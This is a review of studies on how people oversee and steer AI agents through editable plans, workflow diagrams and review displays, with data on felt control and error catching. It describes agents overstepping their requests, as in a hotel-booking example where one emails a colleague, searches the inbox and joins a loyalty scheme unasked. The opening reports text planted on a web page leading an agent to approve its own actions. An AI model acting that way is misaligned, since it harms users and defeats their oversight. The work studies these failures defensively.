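The researchers tested the protections around the plan in 24 scenarios, which included malicious web pages and requests for risky actions. None of these attempts succeeded with the default settings. When the researchers switched the protections off, text planted on a web page could get the agent to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions.

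### Redirecting the agent between steps

Planning in advance depends on people knowing what they want before they see any results. Cocoa, first posted in December 2024, was an early attempt to let users keep planning while the agent works. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) built it for researchers, who often keep their questions and to-do lists in a running project document.

In Cocoa, the researcher highlights a question in the document, and the agent proposes several plans. The researcher picks one, rewrites its steps and assigns each step either to the agent or to themselves. The agent can then run straight through or stop after every step, but it always waits at steps assigned to the researcher. The researcher can also change a step's results before the agent uses them, for instance by removing irrelevant papers from a search. If an edit makes the later steps pointless, the agent proposes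 new ones.

Users have firmer control over a step when they do it themselves than when they reword it for the agent, because the agent has no instruction to misread and can't continue until they finish.

Sixteen researchers used both Cocoa and an ordinary chat window, with the same agent behind each, to work on open questions from their own projects. They found Cocoa easier to steer, giving it a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for chat. Ratings of ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly. In Cocoa, participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and spent 34% of the session passively reading output, compared with 54% in chat.

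Pista, the spreadsheet agent built by Sabouri and colleagues, pauses more often. They first gave eight people a simpler version that ran one step at a time and accepted corrections to any step. Everyone found the corrections useful, but five hesitated to make them because they couldn't tell what would happen to the later steps.

The finished version is meant to remove that worry. When the user makes a request, Pista shows the actions it plans to take and an editable list of requirements it has inferred, such as how to treat missing values. It then changes the spreadsheet one step at a time. After each step, it shows the formula, the cells involved and a short explanation, and the user can ask a question, correct the step or move on. If a correction affects later calculations, Pista works out a new sequence from that point and keeps the old one, so the user can switch between them and compare.

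Sixteen people then did one financial task with Pista and another with the same agent without these features. They felt more in control with Pista, and 12 said it gave them a stronger sense of ownership. They could also explain in more detail what the agent had done, and their corrections were about 13 words long, compared with about 28 for the full prompts they wrote for the plain agent.

The spreadsheets were hardly better with Pista. Participants met 53% of the requirements with it and 50% without it. Slightly more problems were found in sessions with Pista (2.12 against 1.75), but that count includes problems the software flagged, and Sabouri and colleagues don't report the difference as statistically significant. They argue that people caught errors they would have missed in a final review, and some participants described such cases. Others may have checked less carefully, including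 one who trusted Pista more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Sabouri and colleagues also cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which plausible but flawed plans misled people.

Pista's pauses also suit spreadsheets better than most of what web agents do. Pista shows the user each step after it has run, which is fine when the user can go back to an earlier version. The students who watched OpenClaw email a professor needed it to pause before sending the email.

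### Building a workflow from a demonstration or from past runs

Editing a plan still requires people to put their wishes into words. *ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) instead lets them show the agent what to do. In a test of ALLOY with 12 people aged 20 to 24, nine said they were frustrated that language models sometimes act beyond their instructions.

The user first does the task in a browser, say comparing the price and reviews of a phone, while ALLOY's extension records clicks, typing and page visits. Language models infer the user's goal and group the actions into subtasks, which appear beside the page as a tree. The user can add, delete, reconnect or re-record subtasks, reword their instructions, and change which tools each one may use. A program then runs the subtasks in the tree's order, each with its own agent. To reuse the workflow for another phone, the user types what is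 different, and ALLOY swaps in the new details.

Choosing an agent's tools could limit it more firmly than rewording its instructions, since an agent can't use a tool it doesn't have. But ALLOY's agents work through a browser, which can open webmail and payment pages as easily as phone reviews.

Each participant used a different method for each of three tasks: posting about a trip, planning a weekend away and researching changes in immigration policy. Li and colleagues counted how often people were satisfied with the first result.

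| Method | Satisfied at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Demonstrating the task in ALLOY | 9 of 12 |
| Building the workflow by hand | 10 of 12 |
| Writing a prompt for a single agent | 7 of 12 |

Li and colleagues write that ALLOY outperformed both alternatives, but the participants' ratings support that claim better than these counts do. If anything, the counts suggest that having a workflow matters more than how it was made, though differences this small could easily be due to chance. All 12 participants adapted their demonstrated workflow to a similar task within two attempts.

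Participants rated their control over creating and running the workflow in ALLOY at 5.5 out of 7, their lowest rating for any feature. Only two noticed that the tree kept changing while they were demonstrating the task. Most wanted a say in how ALLOY interpreted them, but they were busy with the web page and didn't look at the tree.

*ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) requires much less of the user, because the agent builds the workflow from its own attempts. The agent tries a task and several variations of it five times each. A language model turns the failures into checks, such as whether a form shows the right number of passengers, and the successes into suggestions for what to try when a check fails. In later runs, a model uses a screenshot to judge whether each check passes. If one fails, the agent retries up to three times, then explains the problem to the user and asks for guidance,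 which becomes part of the workflow.

The success rate on 15 web tasks and their variations was 24.2% with the request alone, 48.6% with plans made by Magentic-UI's method, and 70.1% with these workflows. A language model scored the runs, and it agreed with a human on only 78% of the 45 runs checked. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the improvement is still large.

People's edits accounted for very little of the improvement. Before building ReUseIt, Liu and colleagues asked six people to study recordings of failed runs and correct the plans. For three tasks, each person spent about 15 minutes finding the faults and another 15 writing guidance, and their corrections raised success by about 5.4 percentage points. Nine people later reviewed ReUseIt's workflows for six tasks. The workflows succeeded in 86.5% of runs before the participants' edits and 87.0% afterwards, although participants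 were happy to leave two of the six unchanged.

These numbers are evidence against the idea that editing gives people much control over whether an agent succeeds, but weaker evidence against the idea that it gives them control over how the agent does the task. Most of the corrections dealt with missed filters and buttons, which the agent should have handled anyway. A user who adds "only rooms with free cancellation" can get a different hotel room without changing the success rate.

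### Reviewing and reusing a finished workflow

Many people delegate because they don't want to watch the work. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Trace2Flow, a tool built for them that doesn't intervene until the agent has finished. The user types a request in a chat window and sees a checklist while the agent works. Afterwards, the user can click a button to convert the trace into a diagram of connected steps. They can then inspect each step's inputs and outputs, change its settings, add or remove steps, and rerun one step or the whole workflow.

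In 46 sessions, twenty people who used AI agents at least weekly reviewed finished tasks, one per session. Each task contained an error, either in the prompt or in what the agent had done. They judged the result correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the workflow and in 7 of 23 with chat alone.

| Error | Spotted with chat alone | Spotted with the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place on a CV as being in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
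| The prompt sent two groups of articles to the wrong destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt left out a separate list of non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent saved all the customer reviews, not just the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The diagram was most useful when the error changed the diagram's shape. One participant found the missing book list by noticing two branches where there should have been three. The diagram was much less useful for the fictional place, because the steps were correct and only the content was wrong. The error closest to overreach was in the customer reviews, where the agent wrote entries nobody had asked for. Four of the six people with the diagram missed that error. Every task contained an error, so the study can't show whether a diagram also makes people suspicious of good work.

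Participants then did a related task, such as screening the same job applicants for a different post. With the workflow, they edited the old steps and reran them. With chat, they wrote a new prompt and could copy from the old one. They succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions with the workflow and 13 of 23 with chat. They took about 6 minutes 12 seconds with the workflow and 5 minutes 24 seconds with chat. Neither difference was statistically significant.

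Opinions were also divided, with nine people preferring the workflow, six preferring the prompt and five saying it depended, mostly on how much they had to change. One compared the workflow to a toolbox that "keeps everything in control". Others were reluctant to edit steps they didn't understand. None of the five people who complained about having to learn the diagram had recent experience with workflow tools. Six of the seven people with such experience preferred the workflow.

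A workflow that appears after an agent has sent an email can't undo that, but it can keep the agent from sending another if the diagram includes the email. Trace2Flow builds the diagram by picking out the tool calls relevant to the task, and a language model then selects the operations the workflow needs. This process might leave out an act unrelated to the task. Wu and colleagues checked their diagrams only on the study's own tasks, where the errors were mistakes in the requested work.

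### The hotel booking as an editable plan

Suppose the agent that booked the hotel room had first proposed this plan:

1. Find out which conference the user means and when it takes place.
2. Search for hotels near the venue for under $200 a night.
3. Choose the best-value room.
4. Enter the guest's details.
5. Pay for the room.
6. Send the confirmation to the user and to any colleague who is going.

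The agent in the original example did four things the user hadn't asked for. The plan gives the user a good chance of stopping two of them.

| Unrequested act | Where it appears in the plan | What an edit could do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the non-refundable rate | Step 3 leaves the rate open | Adding "with free cancellation" settles the matter |
| Emailing a colleague | Step 6 | Deleting the second half of the step removes the email |
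| Searching the inbox | Nowhere | Shortening step 6 removes one reason to search, but the agent may still look there for the conference dates in step 1 |
| Joining the loyalty scheme | Nowhere, because the offer is on the payment page | Nothing, unless the user thinks to rule out extras |

The plan is most useful for the rate, because "best-value" is vague enough to make a careful reader ask what it means. But the agent didn't know about the loyalty scheme offer when it wrote the plan, so the plan couldn't have mentioned it. A user could add "don't accept any extras" to step 5, but they could also have put that in the original request.

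Among the other interfaces, Magentic-UI might ask before ticking the loyalty scheme box, if the model that judges actions rated this one important enough. An agent that stopped after every step, as Pista does, would show the enrollment only after it had happened. In ALLOY, the user would leave the box empty while demonstrating the task, which would guide the agent as long as the next hotel's page looked similar.

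ReUseIt would be unlikely to catch an agent that enrolled the user in a loyalty scheme without being asked while making a booking. Its checks come from failed runs, and that booking would probably count as a success.

### Small studies, run by the designers

The user studies had between 6 and 20 participants. Most were students, researchers or technology workers, and nearly all were already frequent users of language models. Studies this small can reliably detect only large differences, so the similar success rates with and without Pista don't prove that Pista has no effect on the work.

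The designers can fairly reply that participants usually tried both versions, which removes much of the variation between people. Users of two quite different systems, one for spreadsheets and one for research documents, also reported being better able to steer, which makes a fluke less likely.

A more serious problem is that the people who built each system also tested it, choosing both the tasks and the rival version. Participants could probably guess which version the researchers hoped they would like, and ratings of control are especially easy to influence in this way. The Pista comparison removed all of the system's features at once, so it can't show whether people felt in control because they could see the steps, change them or make the agent wait.

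The same papers also report plenty of unflattering results, which designers selecting only good news would have left out. Most of Magentic-UI's participants didn't say they wanted to use it often, and people in the ALLOY study did at least as well building workflows by hand. The error-spotting result for Trace2Flow is also harder to attribute to politeness, because participants had to reach the right verdict, not just say they liked the diagram.

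Novelty could also inflate the ratings, since most participants used these systems for only about an hour. The exception is Cocoa, which seven of the 16 researchers went on to use for a week in their own work. In the lab, most had handed every step to the agent, some because they were curious about what it could do. During the week, they kept more steps for themselves, such as reading papers closely and developing arguments. Feng and colleagues attribute this partly to growing familiarity with the system. If control had appealed to them only because it was new, they should have used it less as the week went on. But these seven had chosen to continue, and a week is not very long.

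### The cost of being involved

Taking part in the agent's work uses up time that people hoped to save. Eight of Magentic-UI's 12 participants complained about delays, and six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. One participant who made both complaints said that watching the agent throughout "defeats the whole purpose". One of the people who corrected plans before ReUseIt was built didn't want to spend long on instructions for a task when "I would have already been able to do that myself".

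Mozannar and colleagues concede that editing may become too much work as plans grow longer, and they didn't measure whether their system saves time. Cocoa partly addresses the concern about effort, since people didn't rate it significantly harder to use than chat, but those ratings don't measure how much time it takes or saves.

The best reply is that people can put in the effort once and then reuse the workflow. This works well for someone who checks the same prices every week. ReUseIt needs roughly 15 to 53 minutes of trial runs to learn a task if it does them one after another, but the agent does these runs, not the user, and it can do several at once. In the user study, participants gave 9 pieces of guidance on ReUseIt's workflows, compared with 17 on Magentic-UI's plans.

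Reusing a workflow learned from trial runs is less useful for tasks like booking a hotel, because users don't want the agent to make 20 bookings while it learns. Twenty trial runs are harmless when the task is to look up a price, and all of ReUseIt's test tasks involved finding or summarizing information. For tasks that spend money or contact other people, the user would have to supply a demonstration or an edited plan before the agent had any experience to learn from.

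Mozannar and colleagues suggest separating the steps that need the user's attention from those the user can safely ignore. That would make long plans much easier to review, but the agent would have to identify which steps the user cares about. It might well have sorted "enter the guest's details" and "pay for the room" correctly but missed the box on the payment page.

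## Whether felt control comes from seeing the steps, editing them or having the option

The tests of Pista and Cocoa did not show which of their features made people feel better able to steer the agent. If seeing the steps is enough to make people feel in control, a display that nobody can edit would work just as well. If knowing that they could edit is enough, people may feel in control without finding out whether the agent follows an edit. Several studies from 2026 help separate these possibilities, though none does so completely.

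### An editing feature that two people used

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested a Plan Mode for Microsoft Excel. In a Plan Mode, already common in coding tools, the agent proposes a plan and changes nothing until the user accepts it. The Excel version uses one agent to plan and another to carry out the plan. The planning agent can read the spreadsheet but has no tool for editing it. It asks clarifying questions, which the user may skip, and then displays a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. The user can add, delete, reorder or reword steps in the panel, ask for changes in the chat, or run the plan only as far as a chosen step.

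Twenty-four people who regularly used spreadsheets did one task with Plan Mode and a similar one with Act Mode, in which the agent starts work immediately. Some made a household budget and a personal schedule. Others searched through data to choose a holiday and a film.

| Measure | Plan Mode | Act Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Average conversation turns | 5.3 | 3.6 |
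| Average turns spent refining the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Average number of different requirements stated | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Very satisfied with the spreadsheet | 22 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Felt creatively responsible for it | 16 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

The finished spreadsheets were similar in both modes. People choosing a holiday or film used a median of 4.5 columns of data with Plan Mode and 5 with Act Mode. Budgets contained a median of 9 features with Plan Mode and 10.5 with Act Mode, although the Act Mode features were spread over more than twice as many tables. These counts don't measure how accurate or useful the spreadsheets were.

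Only 2 of the 24 participants edited the plan in the panel, and 6 ran part of it. Yet 14 praised the ability to edit or rearrange steps as a way to control or steer the agent, including at least 12 who never edited the plan in the panel. Participants also preferred Plan Mode on nearly every question comparing the two tools, including which one they could better steer toward their goals. Kumar and colleagues call this "control without action" and argue that such features are worth having even if they don't improve the result.

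The figure of two understates how active participants were. Ten people changed the first plan in some way, so at least eight did so by asking in the chat. The study also gave people reasons to mention editing. The Plan Mode tutorial demonstrated the panel and told participants they could change it, while Act Mode had no special features to demonstrate. The comparative questions prompted people to find a difference, but when participants judged each spreadsheet separately, their answers were almost the same for both modes. The preference for Plan Mode was strong only among people making a budget or schedule, and opinions were more mixed among those choosing a holiday or film.

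### Control through clarifying questions

Participants did use Plan Mode's clarifying questions, answering 88 of the 99 the agent asked, and 44% of the requirements they expressed came in those answers. They expressed about the same number of requirements in both modes, but did so earlier in Plan Mode, where only 14% came after the agent had started changing the spreadsheet, compared with 41% in Act Mode.

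This suggests that being consulted by the agent also makes users feel in control. If a user has already told the agent which months a budget should cover and where their income comes from, they have influenced the result and have less to correct when the plan appears. The study can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the panel, because Act Mode had neither.

Questions can also take control away from the user, since the agent decides what to ask. If it asks about income but not about expenses shared with a flatmate, the user may never think to mention them. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility. Their participants answered most questions and usually accepted the first plan, so the agent may have largely determined what mattered. But it was Act Mode that participants more often described as steering them toward its own goals.

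Some people preferred to exercise control by reacting to finished work. The nine participants who stated the most requirements at the start enjoyed Act Mode more, and seven people said it made refining the spreadsheet easier or quicker. One liked it because "You can just change your mind on the fly."

### Three versions of a robot planner

In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the effect of seeing the steps from the effect of editing them. They asked 35 people to have a two-armed robot set a table, prepare a snack or clear a table. Participants typed a request, a language model turned it into a plan, and a simulation showed what the robot would do. Each person did the same task with three versions of the system.

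- With no plan, they saw the simulation but not the steps, and could change the robot's behavior only by writing a new request.
- With the visible plan, they also saw the main steps but couldn't edit them.
- With the editable plan, they could open each step to see the movements inside it, play the movements one at a time, reorder or add steps, and change details such as the coordinates where the robot would put a cup.

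Felt control averaged 3.50 out of 5 with the editable plan and 3.15 with no plan, a statistically significant difference. Felt control with the visible plan did not differ significantly from either. Participants rated the editable plan as more demanding than the visible one on a standard workload questionnaire (37.9 against 29.9). Task success did not differ significantly among the three versions.

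Participants had up to ten minutes for planning with each version. They averaged 6.9 revisions with the editable plan, compared with 3.8 with the visible plan and 3.7 with no plan. They also ran more simulations with the editable plan (7.6, compared with 4.3 and 4.7). One participant said that checking the robot at each step "caused me to slow down".

Schroder and colleagues conclude that people need both to see the plan and to interact with it. Their results fit that conclusion, but seeing and editing could also each add a little to felt control, in amounts too small for a study of 35 people to detect. The editable version also showed more of the plan than the visible one, so some of its advantage may have come from the extra detail.

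Participants' comments suggest that editing played a larger role. Twenty-two said the features of the full version gave them more control. Some found it easier to enter a position as a number than to describe it in words. This may explain why people edited the robot's plans but not the Excel ones. A one-sentence step such as "add a chart of spending by category" is as easy to change in the chat as in a panel, but it is hard to specify an exact position with words like "a bit further left".

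The robot's users also had better grounds for feeling in control, because they could change a number and watch the simulated arm move differently. But being able to do this didn't make them measurably more successful. On the easiest task, clearing the table, the editable plan significantly increased workload, and one participant called it unnecessary because the robot already had the positions right.

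### When people mostly look

Two smaller studies give more weight to seeing. *Mixed-Initiative Context* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Contextify, a system that shows the past messages in a conversation as a map. Users can remove a message from what the model will read next or start a separate branch. Six people designed hardware products with both Contextify and ChatGPT. Li and colleagues concluded from the interviews that seeing the conversation was the main source of felt control, more than being able to change it.

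One participant valued being able to "tell which information is inside the context window and which is not", but also liked choosing what to do with each message, and felt that clarity and control had improved together. Another thought control could come from having fewer, simpler operations. Nobody used a map they couldn't change, so the interviews can't show whether seeing the map would have been enough to make users feel in control.

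*CogInstrument* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning tool that displays the user's own reasoning. When someone planning a trip explains what they need, a language model draws a graph showing, for example, that group size affects the type of accommodation, which affects the budget. Users can edit the graph, and the system uses it to guide later answers. Twelve experienced users of language models planned with both this tool and an ordinary chat window running the same model. Their average rating for trust and control was 5.71 out of 7 with the graph and 3.25 without it.

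Several participants consulted the graph more than they edited it, using it to check whether the model had drifted from their priorities. Some made nearly all their changes by typing in the chat but still said the graph helped them keep the model in check. Participants also found the tool more mentally demanding. As in the Excel study, the system asked clarifying questions that the plain chat window was not designed to ask, so the graph may not be the only reason participants felt in control.

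It is also unclear how much participants should have trusted the graph. One said that "you can clearly see what its decisions are based on", but the graph is a language model's reconstruction of what the user meant, and Wang and colleagues did not measure its accuracy or the quality of the finished plans. Contextify has a similar limit, because users can remove a message from the model's input but can't see which of the remaining messages influence the answer.

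### More editing and less felt control

An image-editing study found that people who edited more felt less in control, which suggests that the feeling doesn't come from editing itself. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (Amin, Dutoit and colleagues, 2026) describes Atelier, an editor that turns a request such as "make the leaves pop" into a few relevant controls with suggested settings. The user can adjust, remove or reuse these controls. Twelve experienced image editors compared Atelier with a version in which they chose and set the controls themselves.

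Eleven participants preferred the version with AI proposals, and none preferred the version without them. Yet they rated their control significantly lower with the proposals. In a direct comparison, six felt more in control without the proposals and three with them.

Participants had many opportunities to intervene and used them. Their own adjustments rose from 11.0 a minute to 26.2 with the AI version, while the time they spent on the task hardly changed. Some of that increase may be an artifact of counting, because one slider in the AI version can move several settings at once. Even so, participants accepted only about a third of the AI's proposals unchanged.

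Amin and colleagues attribute the loss of felt control partly to participants not knowing why the AI had chosen particular controls and values. What the AI was compared with may matter as much. In the Excel, robot and planning studies, the alternative was an AI that did the work with less guidance from the user, whereas in Atelier it was doing more of the work by hand. An adjustable proposal can easily give people more control than an agent that offers no such proposal, but less than they would have without an agent. That would fit the earlier evidence that people's considered judgment of agency, as distinct from the immediate feeling, falls when they give up a choice.

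The study also shows that people can prefer an interface that makes them feel less in control. Participants enjoyed the AI version more and found it better for exploring ideas. The preference for Plan Mode in Excel is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that users felt in control, and the comments about editing and steering are more relevant.

### How little control people need

People may accept a machine's work if they have even a little control over it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) paid people according to how accurately they predicted students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first experiment, 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, and 76% did when they could adjust each forecast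 by up to 10 percentiles.

A second experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

People were about as likely to choose to use a model's forecasts when they could adjust them by up to 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to 10, and they typically adjusted them by less than the limit. In a third experiment, people who could modify the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model forecast better than they did.

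Participants who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts, mainly because more of them relied on it and it usually outperformed them. The same willingness to rely on a system would do harm if it led someone to accept an agent's plan that included an unwanted purchase. The participants' adjustments did take effect, so they had a small amount of actual control.

People can feel in control of outcomes they cannot influence, which the psychologist Ellen Langer named the illusion of control in 1975. She argued that people become overconfident about chance events when the situation has features of a skilled task, such as choice. In one of her experiments, people who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted several times as much money to give it up as people who had received one without choosing, even though picking a ticket had no effect on the odds.

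Using a plan editor whose edits the agent ignores would be much like choosing a lottery ticket, because the user makes a meaningful choice that doesn't affect the outcome. An editor that nobody uses is less similar, because Langer's participants had at least made a choice, while most of the Excel users who praised editing had never edited anything in the panel. Those users had answered questions, though, and there is no reason to think their answers had no effect.

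### A safeguard in reserve or false reassurance

An unused control may be like a train's emergency brake, which passengers hardly ever pull but are right to feel safer for having. On this reading, the Excel users read a short plan, found little wrong with it and left it alone. Several facts support this reading. The users had already told the agent much of what they wanted, and those who wanted something different often asked for it in the chat. The planning agent also could not change the spreadsheet until they pressed the button to run the plan, so they really could refuse it, even if they never did.

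The panel may instead have made people feel safe without making them any safer. Editing gave them less control than refusing did, because the second agent received the edited plan as instructions to follow. Kumar and colleagues did not test how faithfully it followed people's changes. Participants had little reason to check, since a disappointing film recommendation does no harm. People can also want control without paying attention to the tools that provide it, like the ALLOY users who wanted a say in its interpretation but didn't look at the tree that displayed it.

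A workflow editor protects the user only if the user notices an unwanted step and changes it, and the agent follows the change. If a user notices half of the unwanted steps and edits 80% of those, and the agent follows 90% of the edits, the editor prevents 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36% of the unwanted actions. Nearly two-thirds still happen, even though most edits work. A user who has never needed to edit hasn't experienced any of these rates, and could feel equally in control whether the editor prevented 5% or 95% of unwanted actions.

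### An experiment that would separate the two readings

None of these studies planted overreach in a plan and varied whether edits took effect. An experiment with simulated hotel bookings could do both.

1. Participants ask an agent to book rooms. One group sees no plan, another sees a plan it can't edit, and two groups see the same plan with editing switched on. The agent asks everyone the same questions, and anyone can cancel a booking before it starts.
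2. In some bookings, the researchers add a step that the user didn't request, such as joining a loyalty scheme. The other bookings contain only requested steps, which shows how often people change plans that have nothing wrong with them.
3. For one of the editing groups, the harness blocks any action the user has deleted. For the other, the deletion changes the display but the agent follows the original plan.
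4. Participants rate their control before the agent starts and again after they see what it did.

The researchers could then measure actual control as the chance that the agent enrolls the user when the step stays in the plan, minus the chance that it does so when the user deletes the step. If the agent enrolls 95% of users who leave the step in and none of those who delete it, the difference is 95 percentage points. If it enrolls 95% of both groups, the difference is zero, which means that deleting the step has no effect on enrollment.

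| What the researchers would look at | If the control is a safeguard in reserve | If it is false reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the editor | People leave good plans alone but delete the planted step | People leave both kinds of plan alone |
| Ratings before the agent starts | People who feel more in control are at least as likely to catch the planted step | The editor raises ratings without leading people to catch the step |
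| Ratings after the agent ignores an edit | Ratings fall sharply | Ratings stay high because people don't notice |

Before the agent starts, the two editing groups should give similar ratings, since neither can yet know whether edits work. Comparing their ratings with those of the group shown an uneditable plan would show how much felt control comes from just having the option to edit. In some bookings, the agent should also overstep in a way that appears only on the payment page, to test whether people who have approved a plan stop watching for actions outside it.

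The experiment would need far more people than any of the interface studies. If participants edited as rarely as they did in the Excel panel, where 2 of 24 did, it would take about 600 people to observe 50 who edited. An obviously unwanted step should prompt more of them to edit, unless false reassurance is the right explanation.

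## Whether visible plans and records help people catch errors and overreach

The earlier calculation of how much a plan editor protects users assumed that they notice half of an agent's unwanted steps, but that figure was invented. Several experiments have measured how often people notice problems in a plan before the agent starts or in a record after it finishes.

People may be looking for a wrong step, an unrequested step or a missing step. In the hotel booking, searching for the wrong dates would be a wrong step, emailing the colleague was an unrequested one, and failing to check whether the room could be cancelled would be a missing one. A wrong step conflicts with the request, so a careful reader can find it by comparing the two, but an unrequested step may look sensible. A missing step doesn't appear on the screen, so the user has to remember that it should be there.

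People also oversee agents at different stages of the work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. The developers set limits in advance, worked out plans with the agent, watched it live and reviewed its work afterwards.

### Flawed plans that people trusted

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the largest experiment, which tested both plans and live supervision. In a simulation, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks. The four groups of participants covered every combination of two kinds of planning and two kinds of execution.

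- With automatic planning, the agent used its own plan. With user-involved planning, participants could first add, delete, reword or split its steps.
- With automatic execution, the agent carried out the plan by itself. With user-involved execution, participants saw each action before it ran and could approve it, comment on it or replace it.

Participants earned a small bonus for every good plan and correct result. The researchers graded each plan from 1 to 5 and asked participants whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. They then scored each answer:

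calibrated trust = 1 if the user trusted a plan graded 5 or distrusted a plan graded below 5, and 0 otherwise.

They scored trust in the execution the same way, using whether the result was correct instead of the plan's grade.

Three of the agent's six original plans were flawed. The table shows how many of the 63 people with no involvement trusted each plan. These counts follow from their calibration scores because they couldn't change the plans. The table also compares their results with those of the 60 people who were involved in both stages.

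| Task | Grade of the original plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result, no involvement | Correct result, involved in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% | 22% |

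On average, people trusted the flawed plans about as often as the good ones (86% and 87%). Someone who trusted all six plans without reading them would have a calibration score of 50%, and the four groups averaged 50% or 51%. Being able to edit a plan therefore didn't make people better at judging it. Involving users in the execution also didn't significantly improve how well their trust in the results matched whether the results were correct.

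Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, far more than in the Excel study. Some of their changes helped. The plan for the currency task put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction unless someone split the step. In the trip task, the plan was good, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could replace that choice got more correct results.

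Other changes did harm. The alarm plan was already correct, but among people who could edit the plan and not the execution, its average grade fell from 5.0 to 4.3 and correct results fell from 95% to 75%. Across all six tasks, people involved in both planning and execution got the right result 56% of the time, compared with 54% for those involved in neither. Involvement also made the work more demanding and left people less confident.

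A weakness of the calibration score for plans is that a plan's grade didn't always predict the result. The credit card plan was graded 3 but usually worked, so trusting it was more reasonable than the score implies. The trip plan was graded 5 and nearly always failed without help. The currency plan is a fairer test, since it never worked unedited and 89% trusted it. Even there, a reader could have understood both transactions and missed only the agent's rule about one action per step.

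The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than today's models, so its success rates are out of date. Even with a top-graded plan, it got 235 of 717 tasks wrong, and in nearly half of those it failed to produce a valid action. Better models may not have solved the problem of misplaced trust, however. He et al. suggest that the plans misled people because they were clearly structured and covered most of the request. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine". Newer models write at least as fluently, so their plans could mislead people in the same way.

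### Four ways to display finished work

Users who return to a finished task can check what the agent did as well as what it planned. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of this kind of checking, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

The first study used Magentic-UI's ordinary display, which lists the plan, each action and summaries of groups of actions beside screenshots of the browser. It had the same pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks as the Magentic-UI trial described earlier, and apparently the same participants. Of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task, 10 gave the wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. Participants found the record long and repetitive, and several had doubts about what the agent was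 doing but didn't check.

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. Participants saw a question, the agent's answer and one of the displays, and judged whether the answer was correct. They could still open the full record.

| Display | What it showed | Wrong answers caught | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 9 of 23 | 6.5 minutes |
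| Citation | A short explanation linked to screenshots | 12 of 23 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | What a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed | 15 of 23 | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best. People accepted all 12 correct answers they saw with it, so it didn't simply make them suspicious. But each display came with different questions, so some of its lead could be due to easier errors. People also spent the longest on it and returned to the full record most often.

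The third study was a fairer comparison. Twelve new people judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, half of them wrong. They checked four with the ordinary record and four with a version that added requirements, assumptions and links to the evidence for each. The researchers varied which answers came with which display. The next table shows how many wrong answers people caught, calculated from the published averages.

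| Measure | Ordinary record | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 4.5 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when missing a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught errors faster with the new display, but they didn't catch more of them. The two extra correct judgments came from good answers that people had wrongly rejected with the ordinary record. Confidence rose most when people were wrong. With so few participants, all of these differences are uncertain, and the rise in confidence among people who missed an error could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

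Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this may have reduced any difference in results between the two displays. People who wouldn't make that effort outside the study might benefit more from the list of requirements, or be more easily misled by it.

### Why people became more confident

The researchers' display put a green tick on each requirement the agent reported meeting, even when the report was wrong. The ticks could therefore reassure people without giving them any new evidence.

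People also tended to check what was easy to check. Many confirmed that the arithmetic was right, or that a screenshot matched the text beside it, but missed an error elsewhere. Finding three things correct is a reason to feel more confident, but a weak one if the error was unlikely to be among them.

A sensible-looking process also reassured people. In the second study, participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had taken reasonable steps. The flowchart probably encouraged this because it showed the steps but not how well the agent had carried them out. An agent can visit the right website, look for the right price and still copy the wrong number.

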